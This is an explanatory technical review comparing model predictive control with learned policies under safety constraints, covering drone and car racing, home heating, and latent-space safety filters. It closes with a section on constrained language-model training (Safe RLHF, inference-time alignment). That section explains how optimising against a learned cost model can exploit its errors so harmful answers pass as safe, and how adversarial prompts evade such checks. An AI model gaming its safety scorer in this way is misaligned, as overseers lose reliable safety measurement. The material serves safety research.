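In the simple simulator, the planners flew slightly faster laps than the policy but failed more often. A time-optimal flight uses all the drone's thrust, which leaves little for corrections when it drifts off course. Earlier researchers had made both planners more reliable on real drones by slowing them down. With a lower thrust limit, trajectory tracking completed every flight but took 6.12 s per lap. Contouring control took 5.8 s per lap with more cautious settings.

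### The optimiser or the objective

The policy could have won because training finds better solutions than a solver, or because it had a better objective. To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues trained a network to minimise the same tracking cost as MPC. The network's average tracking cost was higher than MPC's in both simulators. It matched the best lap time in the simple simulator, but it and MPC both failed in the realistic one.

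They then compared this kind of network with one trained on progress towards the gates, without domain randomisation for either. Only the network trained on progress passed all the gates in the realistic simulator. The researchers therefore attribute the difference to the objective, not the optimiser. A tracking controller keeps trying to follow its reference even when the drone is late and can no longer do so safely. A policy rewarded for progress has no reference to follow, and it flew closer to the centres of the gates.

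The experiment does not include an MPC controller that directly optimises progress towards the gates. Song and colleagues consider that objective unsuitable for classical solvers because it is non-convex. But the actor-critic MPC described earlier suggests that a planner can avoid this problem by using a learned cost function suited to the race.

For an agent with hard limits, a bigger problem is that neither planner had a constraint against hitting a gate. Trajectory tracking relied on its reference trajectory to pass through the gates, and contouring control only penalised distance from its path. Neither used robust MPC, with a tube or tightened limits. The policy's training, however, simulated the delay and varied the thrust and drag, so it covered some of the errors that the tests introduced. The policy raced better than these two planners, but the comparison didn't test MPC's safety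 guarantee.

### A planner that knows where the gates are

*MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) adds an explicit constraint to contouring control, requiring the drone's planned positions to lie inside a tunnel that narrows at each gate. Every plan must also end in a terminal set, which is a closed trajectory through the gate centres that the drone could follow lap after lap. One version adds a correction to the drone model, learned from real flights on the same track. An automatic search tuned the controller's eight parameters over 600 simulated runs of three laps each.

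| Controller on the real drone | Lap time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, tuned automatically | 5.67 s | 59% |
| MPCC++ | 5.41 s | 100% |
| MPCC++ with learned correction | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

The tunnel and terminal set made contouring control reliable even without the learned correction, but automatic tuning alone did not. This is good evidence that the earlier planners failed partly because nothing in their formulation required them to avoid the gates.

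The comparison with the learned policy is less certain. The policy's figures are identical to those of Song and colleagues, so the two controllers were probably not tested together. MPCC++ flew ten runs of three laps. A controller that completes 85% of its runs would complete ten in a row 20% of the time, so luck could explain the difference. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the success rates count laps instead, because such a controller would complete 30 in a row less than 1% of the time.

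The perfect record also doesn't confirm the theorem. Krinner and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for hard constraints, but their drone flew with soft ones, which made the solver more stable and allowed for model errors. If h is the distance to the tunnel wall in metres, negative outside the tunnel, the penalty is

log(1 + e^(−100h)).

The penalty is 0.007 at 5 cm inside the tunnel wall, 0.7 at the wall and 10 at 10 cm outside it, so a plan may leave the tunnel if it gains enough progress by doing so. The terminal set specifies only positions, although the drone's speed and orientation determine whether it can follow the closed trajectory from there.

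Small changes to the set-up can matter as much as the choice of method. Contouring control succeeded in 20% of runs in Song and colleagues' realistic simulator, but in 100% of runs in Krinner and colleagues' simulator, which was based on the same propeller theory. Krinner and colleagues had tuned the controller in their simulator, and their tests did not use the same random starting positions. They also acknowledge that MPCC++ took considerable engineering compared with end-to-end learning, including work on solver failures and delays.

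### Racing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about which approach is ahead. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) rates contouring control and MPCC++ as more consistent than learned policies over repeated real flights, with similar lap times. *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of their grip. It cites reinforcement learning's victories over expert humans and leading MPC controllers, including those of Swift, a drone system that used only its onboard sensors to beat champion pilots.

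These conclusions are partly about different things, since the fastest controller may not be the most consistent. *Race to Recovery* also gives a computational reason for its conclusion. Near the limit of grip, a car's tyre forces make the planning problem non-convex, and the solver must handle them in every control cycle. This restricts how detailed the model can be, how far ahead the controller can plan and how often it can act.

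MPC remains common in car racing, and *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) reports that researchers favour it over other model-based methods. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) cites a robust version, a 2023 tube MPC controller by Wischnewski, Herrmann, Werner and Lohmann for multi-car races on high-speed ovals. Comparing such a controller with a learned policy would be more relevant to safety than another comparison with nominal MPC.

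Some recent work combines the two approaches. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a learned policy guides a simulated car defending its position, while MPC enforces tyre friction and actuator limits at every step. The benchmark is a reduced version of the same method, not the strongest available defensive controller, so the comparison doesn't settle how the combination performs against either approach alone.

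Full-size driverless cars are also getting faster. Maher (2026) put them a few seconds behind human drivers in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*. Al Zaabi (2026) reported in *UAE team Kinetiz triumphs as driverless racing series A2RL makes Imola debut* that the team Kinetiz won at Imola in September 2026. Race results can't show whether solvers or learned policies work better, because they depend on a team's whole system, including its sensors and the preparation of the car.

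### Equal tuning and equal information

Researchers usually train a network on the exact task and score used in the test, but often tune the conventional controller by hand on something easier, such as hovering. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by comparing learned policies with geometric control, which uses a formula to convert errors in a drone's position and orientation into motor commands. Geometric control doesn't plan ahead, so the study doesn't compare learning with MPC, but such comparisons can have the same problems.

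One comparison gave a learned policy and a geometric controller the same tuning objective, the same training flights and the same information about the next ten points of the path. Matching each of these improved the geometric controller on moving paths. With all three matched, the learned policy scored 14.2 out of 15 on an ordinary drone and the geometric controller scored 13.4. On a drone with a fixed arm, the geometric controller scored 13.8 and the policy 13.6. The policy corrected large errors faster, but the geometric controller had less error once it had settled.

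The learned policy was still better when the drone had to move quickly. When the drone with the arm had 0.79 seconds to catch a thrown ball, the learned policy caught 65% of throws and the geometric controller caught 30%. With 1.99 seconds, the learned policy caught 99% and the controller caught 97%.

In another experiment, Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator that left out the behaviour of the motors, then tested it with that behaviour included. The policy scored only 2.9, compared with 13.1 for a policy trained with realistic motors. The geometric controller scored about 12.7 whether or not it had been tuned with realistic motors. A poor model can therefore hurt a learned policy more than a conventional controller, even though the policy uses no model when it acts.

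### A month of heating with each controller

Racing places most of the weight on speed, whereas heating a house requires only one decision an hour. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers in an occupied house in Indiana for about a month each. Both adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump and planned 24 hours ahead with a simple model of the indoor temperature T:

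C·dT/dt = (Tₘ − T)/Rₘ + (Tₒ − T)/Rₒ + Q.

Here Tₘ is the temperature of the building's walls and contents, Tₒ is the outdoor temperature, and Q is the heat from the heat pump, the sun and other sources. C describes how much heat the house stores, and the two resistances R describe how slowly heat flows.

Ibex-RL, which the researchers class as reinforcement learning, also solves an MPC problem every hour. It first learned to imitate the existing thermostat control, then updated its model and cost function, usually once a day. The engineers fitted the other controller's model in advance and left it unchanged. The study therefore compares two planners, only one of which learns during operation, rather than a planner and a network that runs without a solver.

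MPC ran in February and March 2023, and Ibex-RL ran in January and February 2025. After excluding days with missing data or too little operation, the researchers had 23 days for each controller and 65 days under the ordinary thermostat.

| | Ordinary thermostat | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature as well | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
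| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Estimated work for another house | – | 9 days | 6 days |

Ibex-RL saved more energy largely by keeping the house cooler. The occupants' preferred temperature averaged 19.5 °C, and practitioners usually accept up to 10% of people being dissatisfied. Neither difference in savings between the two controllers was statistically significant. The 95% confidence intervals for the first row are 4% to 31% for MPC and 3% to 38% for Ibex-RL.

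The occupants reported discomfort three times under Ibex-RL. The first report came on the second day, when the temperature had dropped and the controller was still adapting. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had set for that time of day.

Rough estimates of the engineering effort are about four days for either controller's sensors and thermostat connection, plus five days of control work for MPC or two for Ibex-RL. The first MPC installation took about 190 student-days, but 150 of them went into infrastructure that Ibex-RL reused. The team later set up the same MPC method for cooling in only two days, but the model was too inaccurate to deliver comparable savings.

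Learning during operation also created extra work. Communication and measurement failures interrupted Ibex-RL five times and caused about seven days of downtime. When a command doesn't reach the thermostat but is logged as carried out, the controller learns from incorrect data. Ibex-RL's model also drifted until it predicted that sunshine would cool the house.

Neither planner treated comfort as a hard constraint. The firm temperature limit was a separate rule that kept both controllers from setting the thermostat below 17 °C. Mulayim and colleagues showed that both methods can save energy in a real home, but their results provide little evidence about which is better at staying within a limit.

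### Good models and poor models

Reiter and colleagues collected 17 comparisons from 2009 to 2024, covering power systems, buildings, vehicles and robots. Only five included real-world experiments. In most studies with a known model, MPC did better, though often not by much. Its cost was less than 4% below that of the learned policy in two studies and 16% below in a third. Learning did better in some studies with poor models, such as one on an ocean current turbine and one on a system that supplies several kinds of energy, but those studies didn't try robust control.

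*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) proposes a screening test to indicate which case applies before anyone spends hours on training. The test needs only a model and measured data.

1. The test finds a range of disturbances large enough to explain all the measurements.
2. It simulates an ordinary MPC controller and an "oracle" that knows every future disturbance. The knowledge advantage is the average share of the cost that the oracle saves. If ordinary MPC costs 100 and the oracle 89, it is 0.11. When this number is low, better knowledge would hardly help and the test stops.
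3. Otherwise, it checks whether the model's errors depend on the state and action. If they don't, they are noise or a constant offset, and learning probably won't help. The result is a learnability score between 0 and 1.

The researchers then trained policies to check the test's predictions. The table shows the better of two standard learning algorithms in each case.

| Task | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | Cost, MPC | Cost, learned policy |
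|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, noisy speed | 0.11 | – | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pole on a cart, noise in all variables | 0.88 | 0 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Pole on a cart, unmodelled friction and bumps | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | – | 1,332 | 1,346 |
| Drone near the ground, unmodelled air cushion | 0.04 | – | 4.07 | 4.59 |

Learning beat MPC only on the task that passed both parts of the test, and even there one of the two algorithms failed to learn. On the first task, the test took 9 minutes, while tuning and training took more than three hours. The reactor and the drone show that a wrong model isn't always a problem, because feedback can correct its errors.

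The test is useful for avoiding pointless training, but a positive result doesn't justify removing the solver. If the model's errors follow a pattern, an engineer can also learn that pattern and add it to the planner's model. The test's first step is slow for larger systems, taking more than two hours on a chain of masses and springs with ten measured variables.

Schulte and colleagues compare average costs, which can hide rare accidents. But the designer can choose the cost function, so a comparison could use one that counts violations.

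A 2025 benchmark by Akki and Chen compares the two approaches on legged robots in simulation. In humanoid tests by Jeon and colleagues, the network trained without a planner reached a wide range of speeds, but it did so by gliding across the floor, so a single score can be misleading.

### What a fair test of safety would need

Most of these experiments measured speed, cost or energy. The two drone racing studies counted failures, but one used no constraint on the gates and the other used soft constraints. To test safety, researchers would have to give the planner and the learned policy the same hard constraint and the best available means of satisfying it. For the planner, that means robust MPC with a terminal set and a fallback for solver failures. They should test the learned policy both alone and with a safety filter.

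Both controllers would also need the same sensors, data about the machine and assumptions about disturbances. Equal tuning is harder to define, because a planner may need a few hundred simulated runs and weeks of engineering, while a network needs millions of steps and less human work. Researchers could at least report the computation and human work each method required, and let specialists in each method prepare their own controller without access to the final test conditions.

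Almost any controller can trade speed for safety, so a single success rate isn't enough to compare them. Trajectory tracking failed on every real flight at full thrust in one study but completed every flight in another study with a lower thrust limit. A fair comparison would test each controller at several levels of caution and report how often it violates the safety constraints at each speed. It would also record how serious each violation was and whether it was caused by a model error, a missed deadline or a wrong state estimate.

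Researchers need about 4,700 runs of each controller to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at the usual statistical thresholds. For most machines, that many runs is practical only in simulation, so researchers would also need a smaller number of real runs to check the simulator.

The tests should cover conditions inside and outside the assumed range. Suppose both controllers for the braking car must allow for brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s². At 4.2 m/s², a correct robust planner should never hit the wall, so even one collision would mean there is a mistake in its design or software. At 3.5 m/s², the guarantee no longer applies, and the tests should measure how often each car crashes and at what speed.

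## When the constraint is hard to write down or the state is hard to observe

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the limit is a known function of a known state. Suppose the braking car is 9.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, but its sensor reads 10.5 m. The car needs 10 m to stop, so a crash is already certain. But with the false reading, the condition v²/10 ≤ d holds with half a metre to spare. If the policy proposes coasting, the predictive safety filter brakes at only 2.47 m/s² in the first step, as it did when the distance really was 10.5 m. As long as the sensor stays 1 m out, every later problem is also feasible, so the solver never reports infeasibility. The car hits the wall at 3.2 m/s, compared with 2.2 m/s if it had braked fully at once.

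### Adding the estimation error to the margin

If the error has a known bound, the planner can allow for it in the same way as a disturbance. Let d̂ and v̂ be the measured distance and speed, with errors of at most e_d and e_v. The car is certainly able to stop if

(v̂ + e_v)²/10 ≤ d̂ − e_d.

If distance measurements can be off by up to 1 m and speed measurements by up to 0.5 m/s, a car that measures its speed as 10 m/s has to keep a measured distance of 12 m instead of 10 m.

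A planner can reduce this margin by combining successive readings. Suppose the speed is known exactly. A reading of 12 m means that the wall is between 11 and 13 m away. The car coasts for 0.1 seconds and covers 1 m, so the wall must now be between 10 and 12 m away. If the next reading is 10.2 m, that reading alone would put the wall between 9.2 and 11.2 m away, but only distances from 10 to 11.2 m fit both readings, so one low reading doesn't make the problem infeasible.

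*Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) uses sets of this kind because the errors of neural networks that interpret sensor data are often biased (they don't average out to zero) and heavy-tailed (large errors are more common than under a bell curve).

Bounds on the error are especially hard to obtain for cameras. An image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, and no formula links them to the distance from the wall. A network has to estimate the distance, and its error depends on the lighting, the background and whatever blocks the view. Engineers can measure that error only on the images they have.

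Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, estimated a bound on the camera's error that varies with the robot's position. They reduced each image to a few numbers, recorded how far these were from the values expected at known positions, and fitted a curve above the errors. The planner adds this bound to its safety margin and optimises its correction rule together with the plan, so it can choose a route where the camera is more accurate.

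In a simulated car park with part of the view blocked, the planned route avoided the blocked area. The car broke a limit in 1.6% of 750 runs, compared with 6.5% for a planner that assumed perfect observations. The guarantee holds only if the error bound is correct. In a test at 500 random positions, the bound covered 91% of the errors when fitted to 50 samples and 99% when fitted to 500, with no further gain at 1,500. Leeman and colleagues note that the bound is most reliable near the data used to fit it.

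### Learning the limit from labelled images

Some constraints are hard to express even with perfect sensors. A household robot shouldn't spill a bag of sweets, but it's hard to write a formula for spilling in terms of joint angles. But people can recognise a spill in a picture and label it, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used these labels to build a safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*.

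Their filter relies on a world model, which has two learned parts. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from z and the action. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on the labelled images, is negative when the picture shows a failure. The researchers then train a value function inside the world model to satisfy

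V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

This is the reachability value from the section on learned policies with its sign reversed, so a negative V means failure is unavoidable. At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state and switches to a learned safety policy if V falls below a small threshold, so it doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem.

In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In an example run, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A filter that limited the expected risk of failure had a failure rate of 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that the robot left 70% of its tasks unfinished.

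Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm, using a deliberately poor policy for lifting an open bag of sweets. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter still worked when the bag was a different colour or the table had a different cover. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer bag, probably because the dynamics model had never learned how they move. The researchers acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

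A new limit normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training the filter for many possible limits at once. At run time, the user provides an image of what to avoid, and the filter treats latent states sufficiently similar to that image's as failures. This gives a learned filter some of the flexibility of a planner whose constraints an operator can edit.

### When the world model is wrong

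A world model can also predict an escape that doesn't exist. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place, so the filter doesn't detect the danger.

Their remedy resembles the trusted set of UPSi. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and the filter treats strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid. In 1,000 simulated runs of pulling the middle block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, and 20% with the new one. The new filter also intervened in 38% of steps instead of 7%, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.

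Seo and colleagues set the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter will classify a familiar situation as unfamiliar. The guarantee does not cover how often the filter will miss a dangerous situation.

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery area where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low and the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It sets a radius q from the recent errors and uses the lowest value of V within distance q of its prediction. In the slippery area the errors rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

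They also replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier filter. Searching for the lowest V roughly doubled the computing time, to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fit within the robot's control cycle.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With the settings of their simulated arm, the limit is 30% of steps plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds for only 95% of runs. They describe the method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. It can respond only after an error is observed, which is too late if the first error makes failure unavoidable.

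### What the camera can't show and the encoder leaves out

A filter can't act on information its sensors don't provide. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot had to hold a pan of wax on a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a thermal and a colour camera, but failed to do so in 85% of trials with the colour camera alone.

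A third filter learned from both cameras but used only colour images in operation, and it lifted the pan every time. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it had no temperature reading in operation, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures.

A second experiment used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. With colour images alone, the world model estimated the risk of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. The researchers then recalibrated the filter to accept at most about 12% of movements that cause a spill, and the robot spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle. But calibration can make up for a missing sensor only by making the robot more cautious. The recalibrated filter blocked 82% of harmless movements with an empty bottle, whereas a filter with a touch sensor blocked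 40% at the same spill rate.

An encoder may also discard a clearly visible danger, because it is trained to predict accurately and encoding a stationary obstacle may help little with that. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a ball in a simulated maze and a block that appeared only in the camera image. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state produced the same output for both scenes in every pair.

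They compared three ways of using the safety labels, each calibrated to accept 2% of hazardous actions.

| Use of the safety labels | All hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train a classifier on the planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| To train the world model as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| To train a separate encoder for safety | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

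All three meet the target within sampling error, yet the first accepts almost a sixth of the hazards caused by the block. The conformal guarantee covers the average over all hazards. Most of these involve walls, and the ball's position is enough to predict them. A designer who wants protection against a particular danger has to calibrate for it separately.

The separate encoder also interfered least with the task. With it, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, as many as without a filter, but with the first design it reached 39%. However, Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% guarantee doesn't automatically cover the actions a planner proposes.

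### Planning in a learned state space

The filters above do most of their computation in advance. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves a robust MPC problem in the latent space at every step. The planner surrounds its predicted latent states with a tube, sized using the world model's errors on held-out data. A learned classifier must classify the whole tube as safe, and the tube must stay within the region that the data cover.

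The table shows the share of simulated runs without a violation, with about 35 runs per entry.

| Task | Robust latent planner | Same planner without the tube | Latent reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm within a joint limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry a cube below a height limit | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The middle column is the most useful comparison because it differs from the first only in the tube. On two of the three tasks, allowing for the world model's errors accounted for most of the difference. The filter's score of 0% on the cube suggests that it hadn't learned this limit at all, so the last column may be weak evidence about well-trained filters. The planner took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow for a fast machine. The tests on a real robot used a version without the safety constraints.

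The guarantee is probabilistic and covers a single plan. To keep the latent state inside the tube with 95% probability over 20 steps, the planner allows a 0.25% probability of failure per step. Calibrating this requires at least 399 held-out transitions, and the errors in operation must resemble those in the held-out data. The theorem about the tube doesn't account for the classifier's error rate.

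A safety proof about the latent state also may not hold for the real one. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same z, a proof about z can't distinguish them. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a safety proof for the latent system carries over to the original one. It shows which geometric properties the encoder has to preserve, and demonstrates the theory on a pole on a cart and on two vehicles that must not collide. Such conditions are much harder to check for a real environment observed through a camera, such as a kitchen.

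### Deliberately disturbed observations

Sensor errors are worse when an attacker chooses them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the optimal policies for many safe reinforcement learning problems become unsafe under carefully designed changes to their observations. Attacks developed for ordinary reinforcement learning didn't always work, so they studied two others, one that tries to raise the agent's cost and one that tries to raise its reward. Raising the reward can also make the agent unsafe, because a policy that already earns as much as the limit allows can earn more only by breaking the limit. They also proposed a training framework that makes policies more robust.

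Solving the problem again at each step does not by itself protect an online solver from the same false state, as the car that reads 10.5 m instead of 9.5 m shows. An optimal plan may even be more fragile than a cautious learned policy, because it tends to use up all the available margin.

A worst-case error bound does help, because a car that allows for errors of up to 1 m stays safe under any error within that limit, whether a dirty lens or an attacker causes it. The same isn't true of conformal calibration, which assumes that new errors resemble those it was calibrated on. But a safety filter around a learned policy can use the same worst-case bound, so this advantage isn't specific to planning.

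An agent with a dynamics model can also compare each sensor reading with the model's prediction. This reveals a sudden 1 m jump in the measured distance, but not an error that has been there from the start. A second, independent sensor could reveal both.

### The same choice in language models

A language model can also satisfy a limit through training in advance or through extra computation while it writes. The table shows how the terms correspond.

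| | Braking car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | distance and speed | the prompt and the text so far |
| Action | how hard to brake | the next token, a word or part of one |
| Dynamics model | equations of motion | append the token to the text |
| Constraint | the distance stays positive | a cost score stays below a threshold |

The difficulty is reversed for a language model that only writes text, because its dynamics are known exactly but nobody can write down a formula for what makes an answer harmful.

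*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains the model under a cost constraint. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Safe RLHF uses two learned scores, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harmfulness, and looks for the policy that

maximises E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ B,

where x is the prompt and y the answer. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The algorithm is the Lagrangian method from the section on learned policies. It assigns the whole cost to the last token and adjusts the multiplier according to a moving average of the cost scores.

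The cost model learns from people's judgments of which of two answers is safer and whether each is safe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that training pushes the score above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. An expected cost of zero therefore no longer rules out violations, as it did in the earlier examples, where costs were never negative. For example, nine safe answers with a score of −1 and one harmful answer with a score of 8 average −0.1, which meets a budget of zero.

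*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Safe RLHF lowered the cost scores of Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A learned cost model produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than human judgements would be.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the same scheme to models that also take images. Other later methods change the constraint or the training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO turns the problem into supervised learning.

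That 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward off against cost while the model generates text. A developer can then adjust the trade-off without retraining, but a high enough reward may still outweigh the cost.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) aim to constrain each response. They treat generation as a constrained Markov decision process in the language model's latent space and add a safety state that tracks the constraint as the text grows, much as the earlier example included a drone's remaining charge in its state. They prove that solving this problem gives safe responses "almost surely", meaning with probability approaching one. Their practical version, InferenceGuard, also leaves the weights unchanged and outperformed existing methods of this kind at producing safe and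 aligned responses.

This requirement is much stronger than a limit on the average, but "safe" still means that the response satisfies the learned constraint. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low score, the answer is allowed without contradicting the theorem.

As with model exploitation, searching through many candidate answers makes it more likely that the cost model will rate a harmful one as safe. Training against the cost model carries a similar risk, because it rewards the policy for any answer whose harm the cost model underestimates.

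Developers can estimate the remaining risk by having people label new answers from the finished system. But the estimate applies only to prompts like those tested, and a user seeking a harmful answer will look for different prompts.
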